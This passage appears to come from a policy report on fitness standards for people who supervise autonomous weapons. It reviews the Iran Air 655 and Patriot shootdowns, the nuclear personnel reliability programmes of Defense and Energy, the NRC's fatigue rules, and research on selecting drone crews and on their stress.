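I would treat that judgement with some caution. Crowe was a senior officer defending the conduct of American forces, and his first public account of the incident was badly wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that he described the airliner as diving and outside its normal air corridor, while Fogarty found that it was climbing and inside the corridor. The Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* says that another American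 ship, the USS Sides, decided the aircraft was not hostile only seconds before the Vincennes fired. So a crew could read the situation correctly, though the Sides does not seem to have been in the gun battle.

The crew faced almost no punishment. Crowe concluded that the accident "was not the result of culpable conduct". The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that investigators did fault one officer, Commander Lustig, for not properly verifying information he passed to the captain. The regional command had issued an administrative censure to one person, possibly Lustig, whose name the US Department of Defense blacked out in the released file. The defense secretary ordered the command to withdraw the censure.

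### The two Patriot shootdowns

A Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003 as it returned to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British board of inquiry.

As the jet began to descend, its flight path matched the battery computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Those criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just Iraq's. The battery sent an electronic query asking the jet to identify itself, but the jet did not reply, most likely because its transponder had lost power without setting off a cockpit warning. The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted identification mode that all coalition aircraft used, but it did not have the codes loaded.

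The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on spotting false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as it changed course. The crew also knew little about what else was in the sky. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had to reach battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery.

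The British board listed eight contributory factors, and none concerned the health, temperament or alertness of the Patriot crew. The crew trusted the machine too much, but their instructors had told them to trust it. Kahn and colleagues say that when an organisation tells people, through its procedures, to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies in the organisation's decision, not the operator's bias. The American investigation likewise found no negligence, and nobody was charged or disciplined, as the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported.

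The F-18 shootdown later in the same war involved mode confusion, in which a person gives a command that would be safe in one mode while the machine is in another. The tactical director's "ready" order would have launched nothing in semi-automatic mode, but the batteries were in automatic. The recommended reprimand contrasts with the Tornado outcome, perhaps because the Tornado crew had followed procedure, whereas the director had set off an unintended launch.

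The table sorts the causes of all three shootdowns.

| Kind of cause | Iran Air 655 | Tornado | F-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Misreported altitude; stress | None found | Director unaware of the mode, or forgot it |
| Training | Poor discipline on voice circuits | Lessons in trusting the system; little practice with false alarms | Crews taught to rely on automatic operation |
| Interface | Identification equipment that needed moving by hand; no clear display of climb or descent | Overly broad missile criteria; no cockpit warning of the transponder fault | False missile track; "ready" order that released a shot |
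| Rules | Permission to fire before being attacked | Self-defence rules that did not protect friendly aircraft | Launchers on standby while automatic mode stayed on |
| Organisation | Weak air-warfare post; key officer also working the radio | Missing equipment and codes; flight routes planned without regard to Patriots | Standby arrangement that the director did not fully grasp |

An entry in the "person" row does not mean that a fitness test would have helped. If the tactical director did not know which mode the batteries were in, the remedy was a briefing or a clearer display. If the director knew but forgot under pressure, a test of memory under stress might have revealed a weakness, but many healthy people would make the same mistake. The Army could have removed this risk by ensuring that an order to prepare a launcher could never fire it.

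### Heller's case against the ideal human

Heller, who teaches international law at the University of Copenhagen, argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, controls his fear and anger, and does what he intends. Human Rights Watch, for example, has argued that a soldier who came across children playing with toy guns could notice their mother's fear and understand that it was a game. Heller responds that the soldier may well shoot if he is a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours, has just seen a friend die and is in the middle of a firefight.

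He raises the same objection to calls for meaningful human control, because a person at a console has most of the biases of a soldier in the street, and automation bias too.

Some evidence comes from air defence. In one series of experiments, Patriot operators judged whether aircraft on their screens were friends or foes, using conflicting clues presented in different orders. They made more errors when the misleading clue came early, because they held on to their first impression. In another study, naval air-defence officers assessed incoming aircraft in six 18-minute scenarios. They remembered more of the evidence that supported their conclusions, and they paid too little attention to how reliable its source was. The experienced officers were as biased as the trainees.

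Heller concludes that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the laws of war better than soldiers do. His evidence matters for fitness standards even if that prediction is wrong. If people with ordinary, healthy minds make most of the errors, excluding people with abnormal minds will not prevent many errors.

Screening supervisors for fitness has a large effect only if unfit supervisors are common or make far more errors than their colleagues. Suppose a fraction *p* of supervisors are unfit and make *k* times as many errors as the others. If the military replaced all of them with ordinary supervisors, it would prevent a share *p*(*k* − 1) / (1 + *p*(*k* − 1)) of errors. If 5 per cent are unfit and they err three times as often, a perfect test would prevent about 9 per cent of errors. If they err ten times as often, it would prevent about 31 per cent. I made up these inputs for illustration,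 and no real test finds every unfit supervisor.

This calculation counts all errors equally, which somewhat understates the value of screening. A supervisor with severe delusions might deliberately fire on an aircraft he knew was friendly, which no tired but healthy colleague would do. Preventing one such event could justify a screening test even if it did little to reduce everyday mistakes.

Heller also underestimates how much can be done about bias and emotion in normal minds. He finds that most attempts to train people out of their biases have failed. He says the most promising way to deal with emotion is to change the situation in which people choose, as a cafeteria does when it puts the healthy food first. He rejects this for soldiers because armies do not choose the circumstances of combat. That is a good argument about a street battle, but it is much weaker for a supervisor at a console,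 because the Army chooses the Patriot's displays, firing modes and shift lengths. After the Vincennes incident, Crowe recommended that the ship's large display show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, which would have helped any crew, fit or unfit.

### Differences between people and between shifts

Defenders of fitness standards can reply that normal people differ from one another, and some of Heller's own evidence supports this. In the Norwegian study, 41 per cent of the exhausted cadets were unwilling to shoot at unidentified people, though they were just as short of sleep as the 59 per cent who were willing. If the same people would refuse every time, a military could look for them when choosing supervisors.

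But a single test cannot show that resistance to stress or tiredness is a stable trait. The cadets who refused might have given in on another night, or they might have understood the order differently. Researchers would have to test the same people repeatedly and find that the same ones kept doing well. The contrast between the Vincennes and the Sides has a similar weakness. The two crews judged the same aircraft differently, but their circumstances differed as well.

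The argument is stronger for differences between shifts. Research on sleep shows that the same person can be a good supervisor on Monday and a poor one on Wednesday after two nights awake. Tired shifts may also be far more common than unfit people. Suppose that supervisors are exhausted on a quarter of shifts and make twice as many errors on them. By the same formula, replacing them with rested colleagues on those shifts would prevent 20 per cent of errors, more than double the reduction from removing the unfit 5 per cent of supervisors in the first example. These numbers are also invented, and a battery with only two crews may have no rested colleagues available. But the example suggests that a fitness standard should give at least as much weight to the roster as to the personality test.

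Inquiries may also miss fatigue if nobody records it. A Patriot crew shot down the Tornado at 2:48 a.m., in the first days of the war. The published British summary gives the jet's altitude to the nearest foot, but not how long the crew had been on duty or when they had last slept.

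## How are people in other dangerous posts screened, watched and removed?

The US government already sets fitness standards for people who could cause a disaster by misjudging or misbehaving at work. The Department of Defense runs a reliability programme for people who operate, handle or guard nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy, which makes the weapons, runs another for its staff and contractors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees civilian reactors, makes power companies test workers for drugs and alcohol and limit the hours of those whose mistakes could do the most immediate harm.

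Officials who wrote the rules for other dangerous posts had to decide which posts need a certificate, what a clinician should check, who can take a person off duty at short notice, and how that person can return. Anyone writing rules for supervisors of autonomous weapons would face the same practical questions.

### Which posts need a certificate

The military programme covers a post because of what its holder could do. The Department of Defense manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, last amended in 2022) defines a post as "critical" if the holder could directly or indirectly cause the launch or use of a nuclear weapon. A post is also critical if the holder controls launch codes, or has both access to a weapon and enough technical knowledge to tamper with it undetected. Bomber pilots, missile crews and the commanders of nuclear-armed submarines all hold critical posts.

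A "controlled" post gives a person access without that knowledge, or involves guarding the weapons. Crane operators, convoy guards and people who watch the alarms hold such posts. Clerks and cooks in the same unit need no certificate.

The department's controlled posts include the "primary, alternate, or remote operators" of lethal denial systems that protect nuclear weapons, a job that closely resembles weapon supervision. The US military therefore already requires a reliability certificate from some people who operate weapons at a distance, regardless of how autonomous the system is. The requirement depends on what they are guarding, so a soldier who operated the same system at a base without nuclear weapons would not need a certificate under this programme.

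The department tells units to keep these posts to the minimum the mission requires, and officials review the list every year. A visitor does not count as having access if certified colleagues who could recognise tampering are watching.

### How a person gets certified

A certifying official, often the unit's commander, decides whether a candidate is reliable enough. Investigators check the candidate's background to the standard of a Top Secret clearance for critical posts and a Secret clearance for controlled posts, and repeat the check every five years. A specially trained medical officer reviews the candidate's medical, mental-health and dental records. The certifying official then reads the personnel file and interviews the candidate in person. The candidate also takes a drug test and must show the potential to become technically proficient. People in certain command-and-control posts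 may also face random polygraph examinations.

The department does not require a routine psychological test. The medical officer evaluates the candidate directly only if the records are inadequate, and brings in a mental-health specialist only if there seems to be a reason. A candidate with a clean file could therefore join a missile crew without any clinician assessing whether their temperament suits the job.

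Certifying officials look for people who are dependable, mentally alert and emotionally stable, have sound judgement, and can work in an emergency. The people they certify must also have "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty". The department asks officials to make "an overall common sense judgment" and does not explain how to measure these qualities.

The 1985 version of the rules was also vague. In *Toward Advanced Human Reliability Programs*, a study for the White House Military Office, Nelson (1992) criticised it for requiring sound judgement in emergencies without specifying what kind of emergency or how to assess the judgement. He supposed that the department had left the criteria loose so that officials could allow for different circumstances, but he doubted that these officials, who seldom had medical or psychological training, would often overrule the specialists who advised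 them.

Nelson also observed that the programme "selects out", meaning that it rejects candidates with known problems and accepts the rest. This is a reasonable way to exclude someone with a drinking problem or a history of violence, but it is much less useful for finding the people who would cope best with an ambiguous radar track and 30 seconds to decide.

If a unit needs someone before the background investigation is complete, the certifying official can grant an interim certificate. A person with an interim certificate may work in a two-person team only with a fully certified partner.

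### Watching people on and off duty

The Department of Defense requires certifying officials to have enough personal contact with the people they certify to keep judging their performance and reliability. The officials must also be certified themselves by a more senior reviewing official.

Certified people must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability. They also agree to let the certifying official and medical staff look into their off-duty lives, including their police, employment, credit and mental-health records. If medication, treatment or short-term stress might impair someone's work, the official must decide whether to take that person off nuclear duties until the problem passes. After a period when nobody could observe someone, the official may interview them again, order a drug test or, for a reservist, call their civilian employer.

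The department makes the commander "exclusively accountable for determining the fitness for duty" of people in the programme. If a missile officer stays on duty despite obvious signs of illness, investigators know to examine the commander's decision. Directive 3000.09 does not assign anyone this responsibility for the operators of autonomous weapons.

### Suspension, decertification and the way back

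Suspension takes a person off nuclear duties while officials look into a concern. Anyone can recommend it, but only the certifying official can order it. It lasts up to three months at first, and the official can extend it in three-month steps to a total of one year. Suspected suicidal behaviour leads to automatic suspension until a mental-health assessment is complete. An alcohol-related incident, such as drunk driving or arriving at work impaired, also leads to automatic suspension, but the official then investigates and decides what follows.

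Decertification ends the person's eligibility. The department lists nine areas of concern, including criminal conduct, money problems, mental disorders, drug misuse, sexual harassment and security violations, along with circumstances in each that might excuse the person. For example, a debt caused by a divorce counts less against someone than one caused by gambling.

Officials have no choice but to decertify a person who fails alcohol treatment, sells illegal drugs, has a severe substance use disorder, loses their security clearance, or has ever used a drug that could cause flashbacks. They must also decertify anyone whose reliability the certifying official no longer trusts. That last ground is broad enough to make the others almost unnecessary, and it would be very hard for the person to disprove.

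Once the certifying official has decided, the procedure takes about six weeks at most:

1. The official gives the person written reasons within 15 working days.
2. The reviewing official examines the case and may ask the person, the medical officer or others for more information.
3. The reviewing official tells both sides the result within another 15 working days.
4. If the reviewing official approves the decision, it goes on the person's permanent record.

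The manual does not give the person a hearing, though a service may offer more because the manual tells each one to create its own standards of due process. A different official reviews the decision, but that official is the superior who certified the decision-maker for the role, so the review is not very independent.

A decertified person can return if the original problem no longer exists. The head of the service or agency must approve the request, and the person must repeat the whole initial screening. After an alcohol use disorder, the person must also complete intensive treatment, strictly follow an aftercare programme for a year, and pass a psychological evaluation. A person who once took a drug that could cause flashbacks may never be able to return, because that history can't be changed.

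The services have adjusted these procedures. The Department of the Navy's *SECNAVINST 5510.35C* (2016) dropped "temporary decertification", a category between suspension and permanent removal, and changed the timetable for suspensions. The Department of the Air Force revised its *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* to help certifying officials make decisions more efficiently. Air Force commanders are supposed to tell headquarters if any part of the instruction interferes with the mission or with looking after their people, which suggests that the Air Force thought the programme could interfere with both.

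### What the annual figures count

By 15 February each year, every service must report how many certified people it had in the previous year and how many it decertified. The Department of Defense asks for these figures by region, by type of post, and by whether they were active-duty members, reservists, civilians or contractors. The services also give a reason for each decertification, such as a mental disorder, an alcohol problem or another medical condition. A Pentagon office compiles the reports and warns the services about bad trends.

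The department does not require anyone to publish the figures, so outsiders cannot easily tell how many people the programme removes, or whether most leave because of illness, drugs or misconduct.

Even the complete reports would have an important gap, because the recommended form has boxes for decertifications and reinstatements but none for suspensions. The annual figures would not show that a commander took an exhausted officer off duty for a few days, or suspended a lieutenant for two months after a death in the family. The form therefore misses most of the cases in which the programme deals with a person's temporary state.

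### Regular psychological evaluation at the Department of Energy

The Department of Energy gives psychologists a much larger role. Its Human Reliability Program covers staff and contractors who protect, transport or can get close to nuclear explosives or the most closely guarded quantities of nuclear material. The rules are in *Part 712—Human Reliability Program* of the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

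Everyone in the programme needs a new certificate at least every 12 months. Each year a supervisor reviews the person's behaviour, a physician does a medical assessment, a manager considers the results together with drug and alcohol tests, and a security specialist checks the person's file. A clinical psychologist interviews the person before the first certificate and then every year. The person also takes a validated psychological test at the start and every third year after that.

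The psychologist and physician may not begin until the employer has given them a job task analysis, which sets out what the post requires. A psychologist needs to know whether a post mainly involves lifting, guarding or watching a screen for eight hours before deciding whether someone is fit for it.

The department also tries to reduce its dependence on reliable people. Before adding a post to the programme, managers must analyse the post's risks and consider whether physical or administrative controls could make certification unnecessary. If such controls are practicable, managers must use them.

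Each person must take a random drug and alcohol test at least once a year and has two hours to appear. Anyone with a breath-alcohol level of 0.02 per cent or more is sent home and may not do programme work for 24 hours. People who work on nuclear explosives may not drink in the eight hours before a scheduled shift. If a manager calls them in unexpectedly, they must be asked whether they have been drinking.

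An annual test will rarely catch someone who comes to work drunk, because alcohol leaves the body within hours. If a technician were drunk on 10 of 200 shifts in a year, a single random test would have a 5 per cent chance of falling on one of those shifts. The test may still deter people from drinking, but the technician's colleagues and supervisor have many more chances to notice.

Under the eCFR, a supervisor who reasonably believes that somebody is unreliable must immediately remove that person from programme work and tell the responsible manager within 24 hours. The warning signs include moodiness, uncontrolled anger, repeated absence and "the appearance of being under unusual stress". After five consecutive days of sick leave, a person must see one of the programme's doctors or its psychologist before returning to normal duties.

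### A right to a hearing

Temporary removal from the Department of Energy's programme is a precaution, not a finding that the person is unfit, and does not by itself justify stopping their pay. The person receives written notice within five business days. A manager then investigates and may reinstate the person. If the manager still has doubts, the case goes to the certifying official and then to the senior federal manager at the site, who can order treatment or other steps, reinstate the person, or revoke the certificate.

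After a revocation, the person has 20 working days to ask the site manager to reconsider or to request a hearing before an administrative judge. At the hearing, they can bring a lawyer at their own expense, present evidence, and call and cross-examine witnesses. The losing side, employee or manager, can then appeal to an under secretary of the department.

Employees have more protection here than in the military programme, but the hearing still favours the department. The employee must show that the decision was clearly wrong or that extraordinary circumstances justify a new certificate. The judge may not consider evidence that the employee has recovered or reformed since the decision. The judge must also resolve any doubt against the employee, the opposite of the rule in a criminal trial, because the department considers a mistaken return to duty far more dangerous than a mistaken removal.

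The Human Reliability Program's regulations may also expire. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) adds automatic expiry dates to many of the department's regulations, following an executive order by President Trump. Most would lapse after one year, but the department gave the programme's regulations and a few others five years because they protect its personnel, facilities and nuclear material. The rule was due to take effect on 13 July 2026 unless the department received significant adverse comments. If the rule took effect then, the programme's regulations will lapse in July 2031 unless the department extends them.

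### Limiting working hours at nuclear plants

The two weapons programmes look for lasting problems more than tiredness. The military requires "mentally alert" people, and an Energy Department supervisor could remove someone who was plainly exhausted, but neither the military manual nor Part 712 sets a maximum number of working hours. The NRC sets limits for some workers at civilian nuclear plants.

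Covered nuclear plant workers may work no more than 16 hours in any 24, 26 hours in any 48, and 72 hours in any seven days, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Protecting Against Fatigued Nuclear Plant Workers*. They must also get a break of at least 34 hours in any nine-day period, according to *10 CFR 26.205*, the NRC's question-and-answer page about the rule.

These limits are generous enough to permit six 12-hour days in a row, but a Patriot battery could still violate them. If two crews had to keep a battery running around the clock for a week, each would average 84 hours, 12 more than a nuclear plant operator could normally work. If they alternated 12-hour shifts, neither would get a 34-hour break. With three crews, the average would fall to 56 hours. A commander with too few certified crews may therefore be unable to follow a fatigue rule.

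The NRC applies the limits only to workers with hands-on tasks, such as reactor operators, maintenance staff and security officers. The Union of Concerned Scientists gives the example of an engineer who calculates how much power an emergency generator must supply. A tired engineer may make a mistake, but a second engineer has to check the calculation and a third person has to approve it. An operator's mistake can have consequences before anyone else sees it.

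This distinction depends on the later checks actually being done. An analyst who proposes or approves a target hours before a strike may look more like the engineer than the operator. But if everyone who handles the target afterwards assumes that the analyst has already checked it, nobody will correct a tired analyst's mistake.

Plant supervisors also have to respond to visible tiredness. Under the eCFR's *§ 26.211 Fatigue assessments*, the plant must assess a worker whose lack of alertness creates a reasonable suspicion that they cannot work safely, unless the worker is on a break. The NRC's fatigue rules also let workers declare that they are too tired.

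Plants can waive the hour limits, but each year they must report every waiver under which someone worked, with the figures broken down by type of job, according to the eCFR. A regulator can use these reports to find a plant that relies on exhausted staff.

### Changes the NRC has proposed

The NRC wants to loosen parts of the system. Its *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), proposed in June, would allow saliva tests for drugs and would have most power-company employees tested less often. The NRC later extended the public comment period (*Extension of Comment Period on Modernizing Security Requirements*, 2026).

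Nuclear plants currently carry out enough random tests each year to cover 50 per cent of the workforce. Pillsbury's *NRC Fitness for Duty Requirements*, a law firm's summary, explains that the rate would fall to 25 per cent for employees outside critical safety and security jobs but stay at 50 per cent for contractors and people in critical jobs. The commission justifies the reduction with years of data showing that employees outside critical jobs had fewer positive tests and fewer attempts to cheat.

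Random selection can draw the same person twice, so a 50 per cent rate tests fewer than half the workers. If the draws are independent and spread evenly, about 61 per cent of workers would go a year without a test, or about 78 per cent at the lower rate. The Department of Energy's rule is considerably stricter because it requires at least one test per person per year.

Another change would let plants assess a worker's fitness by video. If drug use, drinking or fatigue were suspected, a suitably trained person would still have to be in the room with the worker, because a doctor cannot smell alcohol over video. Video assessment might suit military units with no psychologist or physician nearby.

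The commission would also let plants suspend the normal limits on working hours for up to 60 days when outside conditions force staff to remain on site. Pillsbury notes that the plants would have to manage fatigue in other ways during that time. A besieged air-defence battery would face a similar problem because no relief crew could reach it.

A separate proposal for very small reactors goes further. It would let the owner design its own fitness programme if it showed either that no operator needs to act to keep the radiation dose from an accident within 1 rem, or that no credible mistake by an operator or maintenance worker could push the dose above that level. Fitness rules would be stricter where a person's mistake could do more harm, or where the reactor's safety depends more on that person acting correctly. The same principle could help decide which weapon supervisors, if any, need a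 certificate.

### Concealment and needless removal

All of these schemes depend partly on people reporting their own problems, and people have good reasons not to. Suppose a missile officer becomes depressed after a parent's death and sees a therapist. The medical officer need not tell the certifying official about the death, but under Department of Defense rules must report the diagnosis and any treatment that might affect reliability. The missile officer could then lose the post for months. An officer who expects this may avoid therapy, and the programme would then have made both the officer and the weapons less safe.

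The department has recognised this problem in one situation. A victim of sexual assault who has chosen to report it confidentially must tell the medical officer about anything that could affect their work. If necessary, the medical officer advises the certifying official to suspend the victim, but does not reveal why. The department could apply the same approach more widely, since a commander needs to know that an officer is unfit this week but does not always need the diagnosis.

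The Department of Energy has two rules that make it less risky for people to be honest. Its psychologists may give their results only to the programme's physicians, and a person who is temporarily removed does not automatically lose pay. But people must still report any condition that needs medication or treatment, and they may still lose their certificate.

Observation by colleagues can catch some of what people hide about themselves. Nelson found that the observers' training ranged from none to expert, and that some observed more often than others. Colleagues may also cover for each other, particularly in a small crew that would have to work longer shifts if one member left.

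Screening can also remove people who would have done the job well. Both departments deliberately accept a good deal of this, but their rules on hallucinogens suggest that at least one of them draws the line in the wrong place, because the risk seems unlikely to differ as much between the two employers as the rules do. The Department of Energy requires five years without using the drugs and no later flashbacks, whereas the Department of Defense permanently disqualifies anyone who has ever taken a drug that could cause flashbacks. A person who tried LSD once at 18 could work on a nuclear warhead for the Department of Energy at 30 but could not guard one for the Air Force.

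The Department of Defense forbids the services from adding their own requirements, to limit needless strictness. This protects staff from overcautious local commanders, though a commander can still lose confidence in someone.

Nelson thought the military programme had been "quite successful" overall, with rare but sometimes spectacular failures. He gave no figures, and he found no research on how well the programme's continuing evaluation worked. Two-person teams, locks and codes also protect nuclear weapons, so a good safety record does not show how much screening contributed.

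He was more worried about war. The programme of his day was explicitly for peacetime, and during a conflict the military could bring in reinforcements who did not meet the full standard. Commanders also judged people mostly by how they handled everyday stress, which may not predict what they would do when they or their families were in danger. This is a bigger problem for air-defence crews than for people who store warheads, because the crews' job is to supervise a weapon in combat.

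The table compares the three schemes.

| | Military nuclear programme | Department of Energy programme | Civilian nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Crews, commanders, technicians and guards with access to weapons or launch codes | Staff and contractors with access to nuclear explosives or the most sensitive material | Plant workers; hour limits only for hands-on jobs |
| Psychological checks | Records at the start; specialist only if there is a reason | Interview every year; test at the start and every third year | Fitness assessment when a concern arises |
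| Drugs and alcohol | Drug tests as often as each service decides; suspension after alcohol incidents | Random tests for both at least once a year per person | Random tests equal to 50 per cent of the workforce each year; 25 per cent proposed for some employees |
| Fatigue | No hour limits in the manual | No hour limits in Part 712 | 72 hours in seven days; 34-hour break in any nine days |
| Who can remove a person | Certifying official; reviewing official must approve decertification | Supervisor, immediately; site manager decides on revocation | The plant, after assessing the worker |
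| Appeal | Automatic review by a superior; services set further due process | Reconsideration or a hearing before a judge, then an under secretary | NRC's *Part 26—Fitness for Duty Programs* includes a review process for violations |

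## Can tests and monitoring tell who will judge badly?

A reliability programme works only if officials can recognise an unsuitable person before something goes wrong. The closest evidence on weapon supervisors comes from armed drone crews, who also watch screens for hours and may suddenly have to decide about an attack. The comparison is imperfect because a drone crew flies the aircraft and picks the target, while the supervisor of an autonomous weapon may only watch it and occasionally stop it.

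### What experts want in a drone crew

Wayne Chappelle, a psychologist at the US Air Force School of Aerospace Medicine, has led several studies of drone crews. In *Psychological Attributes Critical to the Performance of MQ-1 Predator and MQ-9 Reaper*, Chappelle, McDonald and King (2010) tried to establish what makes a good sensor operator, the enlisted crew member who runs the drone's cameras and marks targets with a laser. They collected more than 130 descriptions of what the job needs from earlier research and from interviews with commanders, pilots, sensor operators and instructors. They merged the duplicates, kept only the attributes that at least three of the four groups thought necessary, and then reviewed the list with 13 experienced pilots. The list has 21 attributes, including stamina, sustained attention, composure, decisiveness and humility.

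*Important and Critical Psychological Attributes of USAF MQ-1 Predator and MQ-9 Reaper* (Chappelle, McDonald and McMillan, 2011) gives a similar profile for pilots, produced with the help of 82 commanders, crew members and instructors. These experts distinguished a desire to save lives from an interest in killing, and associated the first with pilots who held back until they had properly identified a target.

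Both studies rest on expert opinion. The researchers did not test pilots or sensor operators and compare the scores with their job performance. In 2010 they wrote that it was unclear which mental abilities mattered most, or whether a lack of ability was why some sensor operators struggled. In 2011 they said that a study to check the pilots' profile against objective measures was under way.

Experts can also end up listing everything they might admire in a colleague. Their ideal pilot is self-assured but humble, and competitive but a team player. Few applicants would have all of these qualities, and a selection board cannot tell from the list which ones it can do without.

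One item could even screen out people with good judgement. The experts said that people whose beliefs were incompatible with using weapons often struggled with their part in strikes. A board might reasonably reject a pacifist, but if it rejected everyone who seemed reluctant to fire, it might lose people like the Norwegian cadets who would not shoot at unidentified targets.

### How well do selection tests work?

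The evidence on aptitude tests is firmer. Researchers usually use a correlation, *r*, to report how well a test predicts results. It is 0 when scores and results are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly.

Carretta (2013), in *Predictive validity of pilot selection instruments for remotely piloted aircraft training outcome*, studied 139 students with no flying experience on an Air Force course for drone pilots. About 75 per cent passed. Passing correlated at 0.378 with the pilot section of the Air Force's officer exam and at 0.480 with a broader score called the Pilot Candidate Selection Method, both respectable figures for a selection test.

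The Air Force had no minimum for the broader score. Carretta calculated that a minimum of 25 would have excluded 12 more of the students who failed and raised the pass rate to 80.2 per cent. His figures imply that it would have excluded roughly a third of the failures, but also about 11 students who passed.

Other tests give mixed results. The Air Force and Navy both use a test of spatial orientation to choose aircrew, and Coyne et al. report that its scores correlated with grades and dropping out among just under 1,000 students at the Air Force's primary flight school. *Attention Control Measures Improve the Prediction of Performance in Navy Trainees* (Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues, 2025) examined attention control, the ability to concentrate on a task and ignore distractions. Among student air traffic controllers, whose work is probably closer to air defence than flying is, attention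 control explained 9.1 per cent of the variation in academic results over and above the other measures. The military's general entrance test explained 5.2 per cent. For student naval aviators, adding the new tests made no significant difference. Burgoyne and colleagues call their evidence preliminary because the samples were fairly small.

Most of this research predicts success in training, which is easier to record than good judgement years later. Burgoyne and colleagues cite an analysis of job performance among 10,088 service members. Scores on the general entrance test had a correlation of only 0.24 with scores on practical tests of their work. The correlation rose to 0.39 after a correction for imprecise measurement and for the low scorers whom the military never accepted. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.24 means that about 58 per cent of people in the top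 half on the entrance test will also be in the top half on the practical tests, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

Length of service predicted practical performance about as well, at 0.25. A commander who wants a better supervisor might therefore gain as much by choosing an experienced person as by choosing one with a high test score. The practical tests counted how many steps of a task each person performed correctly, so they have the same weakness as the Patriot crews' evaluations, which mostly tested procedure.

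Even a weak test can save enough on training to be worth using. Burgoyne and colleagues describe a hypothetical analysis in which raising a test's correlation by 0.02 would prevent 15 training failures among every 1,000 air traffic control students, saving $1.5 million. But a test that saves money may still fail to identify the few people who would be dangerous at a console.

### Aptitude for working with automation

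Brady, Shermadou and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Aptitude Requirements for Human Operators in Human-Automation Interaction*, come closer to the supervisor's job. For the US Air Force, they pooled the results of many mostly small experiments to see which traits go with good performance in three kinds of task. The table shows some of the average correlations.

| Trait | Working with automation | Monitoring | Doing several tasks at once |
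|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial ability | 0.52 | – | – |
| Working memory | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Attention control | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.26 | 0.19 | −0.07 |
| Neuroticism (a tendency to anxiety and other negative emotions) | −0.17 | −0.15 | −0.16 |

Mental abilities predicted performance better than personality did. This is a problem for a fitness standard, because spatial ability and working memory are closer to competence than to psychological fitness. Traits that a psychologist might look for in a fitness interview, such as a tendency to anxiety, had correlations with performance well below 0.3. Coping style was a better predictor in monitoring tasks. People who dealt with stress by concentrating on the task tended to perform better (0.34), while those who dealt with it by avoidance tended to perform worse (−0.33).

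The estimates for personality are also imprecise. The true correlation between conscientiousness and how well people work with automation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.42. For extraversion, the range was −0.44 to 0.36, so Brady and colleagues could not tell whether outgoing people were better or worse at the work.

A single personality profile may not suit the supervisors of every weapon. Brady and colleagues suggest that conscientious people may check the machine too much when they are busy. In one experiment they cite, conscientious people relied less on the automation under a high workload and performed worse. That habit would be a weakness against a salvo of ballistic missiles, but it could help an analyst who has an hour to examine a proposed target.

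Brady and colleagues hoped to learn which traits predict complacency, the failing that matters most in a supervisor, but they found too few comparable studies to pool. The survey experiments on aircraft identification do not fill this gap, because trust in AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice.

### Stress and trauma in drone crews

Clinicians look for illness rather than the abilities that selection tests measure. Researchers have studied post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) more than any other condition in drone crews. A person with PTSD has intrusive memories of a terrible event, avoids reminders of it and is constantly on edge.

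Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms in United States Air Force*, surveyed 1,084 Predator and Reaper drone crew members based in the United States, who rated how much each of 17 symptoms had bothered them in the past month. Forty-seven of them (4.3 per cent) met the symptom criteria for PTSD. The researchers cite rates of 10 to 18 per cent among troops returning from deployment, and about 3.5 per cent over a year among American adults. The drone crews' rate therefore seems closer to that of civilians than to that of returning troops, although these studies measured PTSD in different ways.

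Only 49 per cent of the crew members responded to the survey, and 27 per cent did in the special operations units. Those who did not respond could have been healthier than those who did, or too distressed to want to discuss their distress.

The later *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* gives a somewhat higher figure.

That 2019 study covered 715 Air Force drone personnel who had witnessed at least one traumatic event in real time, and 6.15 per cent of them met the criteria. The researchers used a newer checklist and left out people who had seen nothing traumatic, so the result does not show that the problem is growing.

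Evidence from outside the US Air Force is more limited. Gal, Shelef and colleagues (2016), in *The contribution of personal and seniority variables*, studied 41 Israeli drone operators and found average depression and anxiety scores well below the level for a diagnosis, but a low average does not rule out severe illness in a few of them. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review by doctors at Chinese military hospitals, cites a study in which 8.2 per cent of US Army drone operators developed PTSD within 24 months. That figure counts new cases over two years, so it is not comparable with the Air Force figures, which count existing cases at a single point in time.

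Exhaustion is more common than PTSD. Chappelle and colleagues' 2014 paper summarises an earlier survey of 296 drone operators, in which 14 to 26 per cent had high levels of exhaustion, meaning they felt burned out or emotionally drained at least one day a week. Live Science's *Drone Wars* describes a 2011 study in which 17 per cent of Predator and Reaper operators showed signs of "clinical distress", the Air Force's term for depression, anxiety and other symptoms that interfere with work or family life. The rate was 25 per cent among operators of the Global Hawk, which carries no weapons, so killing cannot be the only source of distress.

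Long hours are a more likely source of symptoms. In both the 2014 and 2019 surveys, PTSD symptoms were more common among people who worked at least 51 hours a week. But in 2014, hours and time in the post together explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in who met the criteria. A commander could use this link to argue for shorter weeks, but it is too weak to predict who will fall ill.

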